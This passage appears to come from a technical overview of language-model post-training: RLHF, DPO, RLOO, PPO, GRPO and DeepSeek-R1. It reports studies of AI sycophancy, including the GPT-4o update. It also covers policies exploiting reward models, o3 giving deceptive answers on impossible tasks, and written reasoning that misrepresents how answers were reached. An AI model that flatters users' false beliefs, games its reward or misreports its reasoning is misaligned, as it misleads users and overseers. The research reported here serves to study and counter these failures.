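OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but no test required for release measured it. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

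The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it partly measured the same thing. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model trained to earn approval would do well on them. Google's translation team avoided this problem by asking bilingual readers to rate the systems it had trained to increase word overlap.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight, offer some users early versions, and base training more on long-term satisfaction.

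### How often agreement wins

Evidence that people reward agreement predates the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 human comparisons between pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from those descriptions. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

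The reward model for Claude 2 had a more serious weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested it on responses to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a response that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the error, the correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers made the test difficult by selecting the most persuasive of 4,096 agreeing responses.

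In more recent experiments, people judged responses to their own situations. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than others, in both hypothetical cases and live conversations. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object that research on sycophancy doesn't examine how people perceive it. The quality ratings only partly address this objection, because people may like a response without noticing that it flatters them.

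*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when a biased reward changes a model's behaviour. Weak training pressure makes the model agree more with a false belief when agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. In the example with one added signal, "Sydney." gets a reward of 0.6 and the other two answers average 0.92, so training reduces agreement. With two added signals, "Sydney." gets 1.2 and the other answers average 1.04, so training increases agreement.

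They measured this gap in public reward models, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt that contained a user's mistake. Agreeing responses earned more reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they picked the highest-scoring of several responses, choosing from more responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Reward models thus favour correction in most cases, but the exceptions are frequent enough to affect many conversations.

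Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the response, because that person may share the mistake. ChatGPT users who rate replies are judging responses to their own prompts. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture on this kind of feedback.

### Sycophancy before reinforcement learning

Sycophancy can come from pretraining as well as from the reward. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models from different stages of training on multiple-choice questions. Adding a claim such as "I think the answer is B" to the prompt moved even models that had only been pretrained towards B, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's.

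Giving in to an objection has a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, the pretrained models mostly kept their answer. Every model with further training, even SFT alone, abandoned it more often. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT version gave in most, and the next stage, DPO, reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights and only two conversation turns, so larger models in long conversations may behave differently.

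Claude 2 was also sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues argue that training would have removed this sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it, but some forms increased.

### Correcting the reward

One remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example with two added signals, this penalty is 0.16, which returns "Sydney." to its starting probability of 0.5 and keeps the ratio between the other two answers unchanged. But half the answers are still wrong, because the penalty only prevents an increase. This remedy also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

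*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a reward that needs no human labels or correct answers. It uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey scoring rule that gives higher scores to answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. Here the respondents are several responses from one model. Sycophancy fell, but it fell nearly as much when the reward covered only the predictions, and the researchers could not establish why. Because the method rewards answers that the model's knowledge supports, it would also preserve the model's mistakes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also takes its target from the model, but uses no reward. The model learns to answer a question that includes the user's wrong suggestion the same way it answered the question without the suggestion.

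According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal when training GPT-5. On a fixed test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052. In early tests with real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. The new reward probably contributed to these drops, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. If the test scored responses in much the same way as the training did, it may have missed the same forms of flattery that the reward missed.

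### Model judges and written policies

Developers now have several ways to reward answers that no program can mark as right or wrong. A language model can judge the answers, as in Lee and colleagues' direct ratings, and a written policy can define what the model should look for. A rubric divides the standard into separate criteria. The judge marks each criterion, and a program combines the marks into a reward. People still decide what to reward, by writing criteria as well as by comparing answers.

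GPT-5's safety training also follows a written policy. Earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse, but GPT-5 learned to be as helpful as the policy allows, so it can answer a question in general terms when the details could be dangerous. OpenAI also rewarded GPT-5's reasoning model for admitting that it could not complete an impossible task. When researchers removed the images from questions about charts, the model gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3.

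The judges that evaluate a model's responses also need to be checked. For GPT-5's evaluations, OpenAI used a language model with web access to find factual errors, and people who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's responses to people in distress after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. It again used language models to check the new version for disallowed content.

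## Tülu and other learning algorithms for the same human preferences

Anthropic and OpenAI changed the source of the reward, which also changed what training aimed for. If developers keep the same comparisons and change only the learning algorithm, the target should stay the same, and only the resources training needs and how close the model gets to the target should differ. The Tülu models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, are a good case for testing this. Ai2 (2025) publishes its models' data and training code as well as their weights, so outsiders can repeat a run with one part changed.

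In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They began with supervised fine-tuning, continued with preference tuning and ended with a short stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. GPT-4o rather than people supplied the preference labels. For preference tuning, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on stored comparisons without a separate reward model. They also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which did about as well as DPO or slightly worse and needed far more computation.

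A later model, DR Tulu, writes long research reports. According to infoDOCKET's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence Releases Ai2 DR Tulu* (2025), it can search Google, read whole web pages and retrieve paragraphs from open-access papers.

### From the best policy to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the best policy under a KL penalty, π*. Solved for the reward, the formula for this policy becomes

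r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real model. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*, gives the DPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l:

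loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / ρ(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / ρ(y_l | x) ) ).

The capital-city example confirms the algebra. The starting probabilities are 0.5 for "Sydney." (A), 0.3 for "Canberra." (B) and 0.2 for "Canberra?" (C). With β = 0.5, the best policy changes them to 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17. The logarithm of the ratio of new to starting probability, calculated before rounding, is 0.82 for B and −1.18 for A. Multiplying the difference of 2 by β gives 1, which is the reward gap between the two answers. The same calculation for B and C gives a reward gap of 0.5.

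The values of β log(π*/ρ) are −0.59, 0.41 and −0.09, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5, each lowered by β log Z = 0.59. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can represent any reward function in this way, up to a constant for each prompt. The policy and the reference model together therefore serve as the reward model.

Training also needs no sampling loop. Both responses are already in the dataset, and the network can compute their log probabilities directly, so backpropagation runs from the loss to the weights without passing through a random sampling step. Training needs two networks, the policy and the reference model, while PPO needs four.

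Each update moves the weights in the direction

β σ( r̂_l − r̂_w ) [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ],

where r̂ is β log(π/ρ) for the response in question. The update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it is larger when the policy ranks the two wrongly. At the start π equals ρ, both values of r̂ are 0, and the factor σ is 0.5. From there the updates balance as they do for a reward model, once the gap matches how often people prefer one response to the other. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the language model degenerate.

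In tests on models with up to 6 billion weights, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and it matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### Responses that nobody compared

The derivation guarantees that DPO gives the same policy as RLHF only if the comparisons cover the responses that matter. Suppose the dataset compares "Canberra." with "Sydney." but doesn't include "Canberra?". The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two responses. A policy with probabilities 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17 for these three responses therefore has the same loss as one with 0.018, 0.082 and 0.90, although the second policy gives the hesitant answer "Canberra?" 90% of the time and the first only 17%.

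PPO would treat the two policies differently, because it samples from the policy and penalizes departures from the reference model. The KL penalty is 0.17 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. A reward model that had not been trained on "Canberra?" might score it inaccurately, but the penalty would still apply.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy PPO can reach by optimising a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some policies that minimise the DPO loss. In their extreme case, DPO can give a probability of 0.9 to a response that the reference model never produces. Real language models give every text some probability, so Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. One response did not appear in the comparisons,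 yet DPO raised its probability from 0.11 to 0.23.

The same weakness appeared with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model and a public dataset of safety comparisons. The model had undergone SFT on general instructions, so its own responses differed from those in the dataset. DPO raised the share of safe responses from 41.6% to 55.4%, and PPO raised it to 99.5%. DPO reached 71.8% when the model was first fine-tuned on the dataset's safe responses.

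Xu and colleagues then generated new responses with the latest policy, had a reward model label them, and repeated DPO for four rounds. After this, 99.9% of the responses were safe, but they scored far below PPO's on helpfulness. The procedure also required the reward model and the sampling that DPO was meant to remove.

### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

PPO can also lose parts without giving up fresh samples. Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, draws k responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each. If R is the reward after the KL penalty, the gradient estimate is

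(1/k) Σ_i [ R(y_i) − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R(y_j) ] ∇ log π(y_i).

Suppose the model answers "Sydney." twice, "Canberra." once and "Canberra?" once. Without the penalty, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0.5. Each "Sydney." has a baseline of 0.5 and an advantage of −0.5. "Canberra." has an advantage of 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83, and "Canberra?" has one of 0.5 − 1/3 = 0.17.

Each response's baseline excludes its own reward, so subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient. Google's translation team had used the average reward of all 15 samples as the baseline, including the sample being scored, which only multiplies the advantages by 14/15.

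With two samples, RLOO's update is similar to DPO's. Both are multiples of the same difference of gradients, ∇ log π for the better response minus ∇ log π for the worse. RLOO multiplies this difference by half the gap between the reward model's scores for two responses the current policy has just written. DPO uses a stored pair instead, and its multiplier shrinks as the policy learns to rank that pair correctly.

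| | PPO | RLOO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text it trains on | New responses | Several new responses per prompt | Stored pairs |
| Baseline | A trained value function | The other responses' rewards | None |
| Networks during training | 4 | 3 | 2 |

### Whether a pretrained model needs PPO's machinery

*Back to Basics* argues that PPO solves problems that language models mostly don't have. PPO's value function reduces noise in the gradient, and its clip prevents destructive updates. Both matter for an agent that starts with random weights. But after SFT, a language model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. In the Llama model tested, after the first token of a response, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 had over 90%.

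The experiments removed PPO's parts in turn. Lowering λ makes advantage estimates less noisy but more dependent on the value function's predictions. Lowering it from 1 to 0.95, then 0.5, then 0 reduced the reward each time. The clip took effect less than 5% of the time, and training went at least as well without it. With the clip and the probability ratio both removed and λ set to 1, PPO becomes an ordinary policy gradient for each token with a learned baseline.

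The final comparison used GPT-4 as the judge. It compared each method's outputs with reference summaries of Reddit posts, or with the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data. The figures are percentages of wins:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
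| Imitating the best of 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient for each token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with two samples beat imitation of the best of four in two of the three columns, because it also learns from the responses that imitation discards. It was also more robust when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, because noise can give the wrong response the highest reward, and imitation then trains on that response alone.

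PPO's dialogue results are suspiciously poor. With Llama, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples and 104.4 for DPO. The PPO policy answered a question about stretching with a single short sentence, which may be a problem that better settings would fix. There is a good case that language models can do without the value function and the clip, but the size of PPO's deficit is less certain because no people judged the responses and other teams got much better results from PPO.

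### How much PPO's settings matter

Xu and colleagues show how much PPO's results can depend on its settings alone. They trained a code model with 34 billion weights to solve programming problems, with a reward of 10 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. After SFT, the model solved 38.6% of introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with batches of 64 cut this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread brought it back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. The reward was the same throughout, so a result reported for "PPO" may depend mostly on the batch size.

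The tuned PPO also beat DPO in dialogue. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. On a harder set of programming contests, PPO raised the model's pass rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. The labels in the programming tests came from running the programs, not from anyone's preferences. PPO did not always help, since a 7-billion-parameter code model solved 29.4% of the introductory problems after PPO, slightly fewer than the 30.0% it solved after SFT.

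### Changing one part at a time

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the algorithm's effect with those of the other parts. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, and scored each trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The starting model averaged 56.8.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Average score |
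|---|---|---|
| Preference data: worst to best of 14 datasets | DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| Algorithm: DPO to PPO | The best dataset, UltraFeedback | 61.0 to 62.2 |
| Reward model: 13 to 70 billion weights | UltraFeedback, PPO | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Prompts: more maths and code | UltraFeedback's comparisons, PPO, the larger reward model | 62.8 to 62.4 |

Fourteen datasets leave more room for a wide spread of scores than two algorithms do. The gap between the two best datasets was 1.8 points, not much more than the 1.2 points gained by switching to PPO. But switching algorithms did not fully undo the harm from poor preference data. Training with DPO on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena lowered the safety score from 91.8 to between 58 and 67, and training with PPO on the 2023 votes still gave only 79.4. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers generally preferred more toxic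 responses.

More data was not necessarily better. HelpSteer, with 9,270 comparisons based on human ratings, led to an average score of 58.0, and Anthropic's dialogue data, with 158,530 comparisons, led to 58.1. HelpSteer's annotators rated qualities such as helpfulness separately. A language model labelled UltraFeedback's 60,908 comparisons, which also included separate ratings. Averaging these ratings worked slightly better than using a single overall score (61.0 against 60.3).

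PPO beat DPO on all five datasets used to compare them, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering a maths problem, which may account for their higher reasoning score.

PPO led DPO in coding partly because it caused less forgetting. The SFT model scored 45.1 in coding. Training on comparisons from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange lowered the score to 42.4 with DPO and raised it to 46.4 with PPO. On the Nectar dataset, DPO scored 39.0 and PPO scored 45.6. PPO trains on text that the model itself writes and penalises drift on that text. This may disturb existing skills less than DPO, which raises and lowers the probabilities of responses the model didn't write. Neither algorithm reduced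 the coding score with UltraFeedback, so forgetting also depends on the data.

Ivison and colleagues found that a better reward model improved PPO's results less than tests of the reward model had suggested. When they used reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, the 70-billion-parameter model raised the average score by 10.3 points and the 13-billion-parameter model raised it by 5.8. After PPO, the average scores differed by only 0.6 points. Most of that difference came from school maths problems, where accuracy was 53% with the smaller reward model and 58% with the larger one.

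The effect of the prompts depended on the reward model. With prompts from the maths benchmark's training set, the 70-billion-weight reward model raised accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. The smaller reward model, trained on UltraFeedback, did worse with maths prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, probably because it had never learned to score maths answers. DPO can't use prompts that lack labelled responses.

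The team repeated the main comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the larger reward model 65.8. (The paper's text puts DPO ahead, contrary to its table.) Adding maths and code prompts then lowered the average to 58.9. In Lambert and colleagues' later test for Tülu 3, PPO had no advantage over DPO, so even within one institute the ranking changed with the model and the data.

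### Fresh samples without fresh judgements

When Ziegler and colleagues collected choices online, people judged the model's new responses, so training gained information. PPO and RLOO with a fixed reward model also sample new responses, but no person judges them, so all the information about human preferences comes from the stored comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with such a reward model then produces the same policy as training directly on the comparisons, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions and training finds the exact optimum.

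They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO to train both an offline and an online version. The offline version trained on the stored pairs. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same stored pairs ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair. Both versions used the same settings and number of updates. The online version had the higher win rate as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers reduced the amount of preference data.

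The experiment rules out a better optimiser as the cause, and Swamy and colleagues tried to rule out other causes as well:

- Offline methods control drift from the reference model poorly, as the case of "Canberra?" shows. This probably contributes, but both versions used the same form of penalty, and earlier attempts to add a proper KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap.
- Extra samples might make the search easier even if they carry no new information. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely improved the online version.
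- Reward models might make better use of varied data. An online round still improved the offline policy when every stored response came from a single SFT model.
- Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar responses. They did, but they also predicted held-out preferences better on familiar ones, which leaves open why the reward model learned more from the same comparisons.

They favour the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In their maze example, a few comparisons can teach a network that a good path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but an agent walking the maze has to know the right direction at every square. A network that learns simple functions from fewer examples will therefore learn the judge first. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple judge, while DPO has to search among all policies.

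If this explanation is right, fresh samples should stop helping where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried summaries of only two words, and the online version's advantage fell to about one percentage point at most. They also replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To judge by that standard, a model would have to know the reference summaries, so it could also write them. The online round brought no improvement, although the policy could still improve, since another pass of offline training raised the score a little.

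The gap in the two-word test may also have closed because very short summaries leave fewer good responses outside the stored comparisons. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by coverage.

Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries about as well as large reward models did, which suggests that summaries are easy to judge. Maths may be different, since Ivison and colleagues' larger reward model helped more with maths than with anything else.

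If Swamy and colleagues are right, the advantage of fresh samples should vanish once there are enough comparisons to teach the policy directly. The advantage should grow for tasks that require long planning, such as multi-turn conversations or agent tasks, but they did not test this.

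## DeepSeek-R1: checked answers in place of a reward model

Tülu 3's training ended with a short stage on tasks whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such tasks for most of its training. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from January of that year. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or a reward model. DeepSeek-R1 combined this training with SFT and, at the very end, preference rewards. A revised account appeared in *Nature* in September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

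| Part | R1-Zero | R1, final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question that has a checkable answer | The same, plus general requests |
| Agent | DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model | The base model after SFT on about 800,000 responses |
| Reward function | A program that checks the answer and the format | The same checks, a score for keeping to one language and, for the last 400 steps, two reward models |
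| Learning algorithm | GRPO | GRPO |

The base model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT for R1-Zero because human-written solutions often leave out steps such as checking one's work, and imitating them might keep the model from finding better methods. Their training problems included 26,000 maths questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and a set of programming tasks. They left out mathematical proofs because it was too hard to determine whether a proof was correct.

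For a maths question, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, a compiler runs the model's code on a set of tests. A second, equally weighted reward encourages the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections, but neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning.

A program that compares answers or runs tests has no gradient, but as with BLEU, the policy gradient needs only the score.

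### Group relative policy optimisation

GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clip but replaces the value function with a comparison among answers to the same question. The policy writes G answers, the program scores them, and answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the G rewards. All tokens in an answer share its advantage.

Suppose we ask the model for the capital of Australia, and the checker checks only the city's name. The model answers "Canberra.", "Sydney.", "Sydney." and "Canberra?", which earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The hesitant "Canberra?" now earns as much as the plain answer because this checker ignores punctuation.

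If all four answers had been "Sydney.", every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be 0. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The reward would then contribute nothing to the gradient:

Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i) = 0.

The same happens when all the answers are right. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts will fail all 16 about 85% of the time, and it then learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model has the most to learn from such problems.

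One correction, called dynamic sampling, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward, so the questions left in the batch all affect the policy. It doesn't make the hardest problems more useful. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) instead changes the task, using hard problems as starting points for new ones matched to the model's current ability.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the average update in a large group is

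∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The divisor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but about 0.1 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Very hard and very easy questions therefore get about five times as much weight, relative to questions where p is 0.5, as they would if GRPO maximised the average reward.

The original GRPO also divides each answer's update by the answer's length. Each token in a long wrong answer is therefore penalized less than one in a short wrong answer, which can make wrong answers longer. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, drops both divisions.

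### What GRPO saves

A value function is usually about as large as the policy, so PPO would have required DeepSeek to train a second very large network. That network would also have had to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer, which is hard because the model may correct its own mistakes later in a long chain of reasoning.

Guo and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on maths problems with a 16-billion-weight model. With λ = 0.95, the usual setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ = 1, which makes PPO rely less on the value function, it came close to GRPO. GRPO's advantage was therefore mainly practical, since it needed less memory and tuning.

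DeepSeek also loosened the limits on how far the policy could move. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, the clipping parameter ε was 10, compared with 0.2 for InstructGPT, so the clip takes effect only when a good answer has become more than 11 times as likely. Lower values had cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse.

GRPO puts the KL penalty directly in the objective, whereas PPO deducts it from the reward at every token. Guo and colleagues suspect that PPO's approach discourages long answers, because the deductions add up over more tokens. They set the penalty's coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy changed but did not keep it close to the base model.

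R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers in all. InstructGPT's run had 256,000.

### From R1-Zero to R1

AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students. On the 2024 questions, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%.

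The answers also became much longer, although the reward did not directly favour length. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. In one answer the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait" and started again, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment". The use of "wait" rose sharply after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the apparent change in reasoning may therefore come from the higher length limit.

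R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, because the checker did not penalize either problem. To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek alternated SFT with reinforcement learning. The table shows the scores after each stage. Codeforces is a site for programming contests, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge answers to general questions.

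| Model or stage | AIME 2024, % | Codeforces rating | IFEval, % | AlpacaEval 2.0, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| SFT on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 74.0 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Base model after SFT on 800,000 responses | 78.1 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with preference rewards added (R1) | 79.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

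The first SFT stage made the model better at following instructions but worse at AIME maths problems. Reinforcement learning on checked answers then recovered most of the loss in maths and had little effect on instruction following, as measured by IFEval. For the next SFT stage, the team sampled solutions from the newly trained model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples on subjects such as writing and translation.

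R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on AIME, where o1 scored 79.2% and GPT-4o 9.3%. Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, not counting the base model. These scores are now dated, but the method is still in use. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential". *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) describes RLVR as a standard way to turn a pretrained model into a strong mathematical reasoner.

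### Reward models at the end of training

Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training. Retraining a reward model to correct its errors would have taken a lot of compute and complicated the training process.

But no program can check whether a story is good or an explanation is helpful. For general requests, the team therefore trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had judged. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference. The team also matched the overall lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not simply give longer ones higher scores. A second reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe,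 scored safety.

The final stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400. With more steps on these rewards, the policy began to exploit the helpfulness model, and its reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that preference rewards were feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

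The final stage raised R1's score on Arena-Hard, another test judged by a language model, from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of this gain may be specific to the test, because DeepSeek-V3 had used Arena-Hard's prompt format when it judged the training pairs. Human votes on Chatbot Arena are separate evidence that people liked R1's answers. A week after its release, R1 shared first place there in a ranking that corrects for style.

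### The objection that RLHF is "barely" reinforcement learning

In August 2024, five months before R1, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a post called *RLHF is just barely RL*. He compared RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning the game. To train it by RLHF, people would have to compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions and choose the one they preferred in each. A reward model would learn to imitate these choices, and the program would learn to play moves that led to positions that looked good to people.

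Karpathy gives two reasons why this would fail: people can misjudge who will win from a position, and the program would soon find bad positions that the reward model scores highly. He argues that such overoptimisation is why developers have to stop RLHF on language models after a few hundred or thousand steps. Willison (2024) quotes his conclusion that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale.

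He still thought RLHF was useful, because people who can't write a good poem can often pick the best of several. According to The Decoder, he saw it as a stopgap until conventional reinforcement learning became feasible for language models.

The objection is to the reward function rather than the learning algorithm, since RLHF and AlphaGo-style training can both use policy gradients, and R1 used GRPO with both checked answers and preference rewards. DeepSeek's experience supports Karpathy's point about exploitation. R1-Zero kept improving over 10,400 steps with checked answers, while the team had to limit preference rewards to 400 steps. By December 2025, Karpathy described RLVR as the "new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

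The comparison with Go fits maths contests and programming puzzles, which have a clear result, but over half of InstructGPT's customer requests were for generation or brainstorming. If someone asks for a joke, the aim is to make that person laugh, and there is no hidden score that their judgement approximates. The reward model predicts that judgement imperfectly, so Karpathy's second reason still applies. Lambert notes that reasoning models trained with large amounts of RLVR still use a great deal of RLHF.

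### What a checker lets through

A checker can also reward a lucky guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time. GRPO then reinforces every token of the response, including any bad reasoning before the guess. Numerical answers make guessing harder but don't rule it out. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read an RL-trained model's solutions to the six AIME problems it solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. For two of those problems, the model had never reached the right answer by correct reasoning.

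*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a reader could work out a model's answer from its written reasoning and whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Rewarding correct answers did not ensure either. A model trained this way may therefore be accurate even though its written reasoning is a poor guide to how it reached the answer.

DeepSeek had to create its own tests for 7,655 programming contest problems because the official ones were not public. A language model wrote programs to generate test cases. The team used correct submissions to remove invalid cases, then kept the cases that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. The resulting checker is much more exact than a model of human preferences, but it can still accept a program that fails on inputs the tests don't cover.

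### New abilities or old ones made reliable

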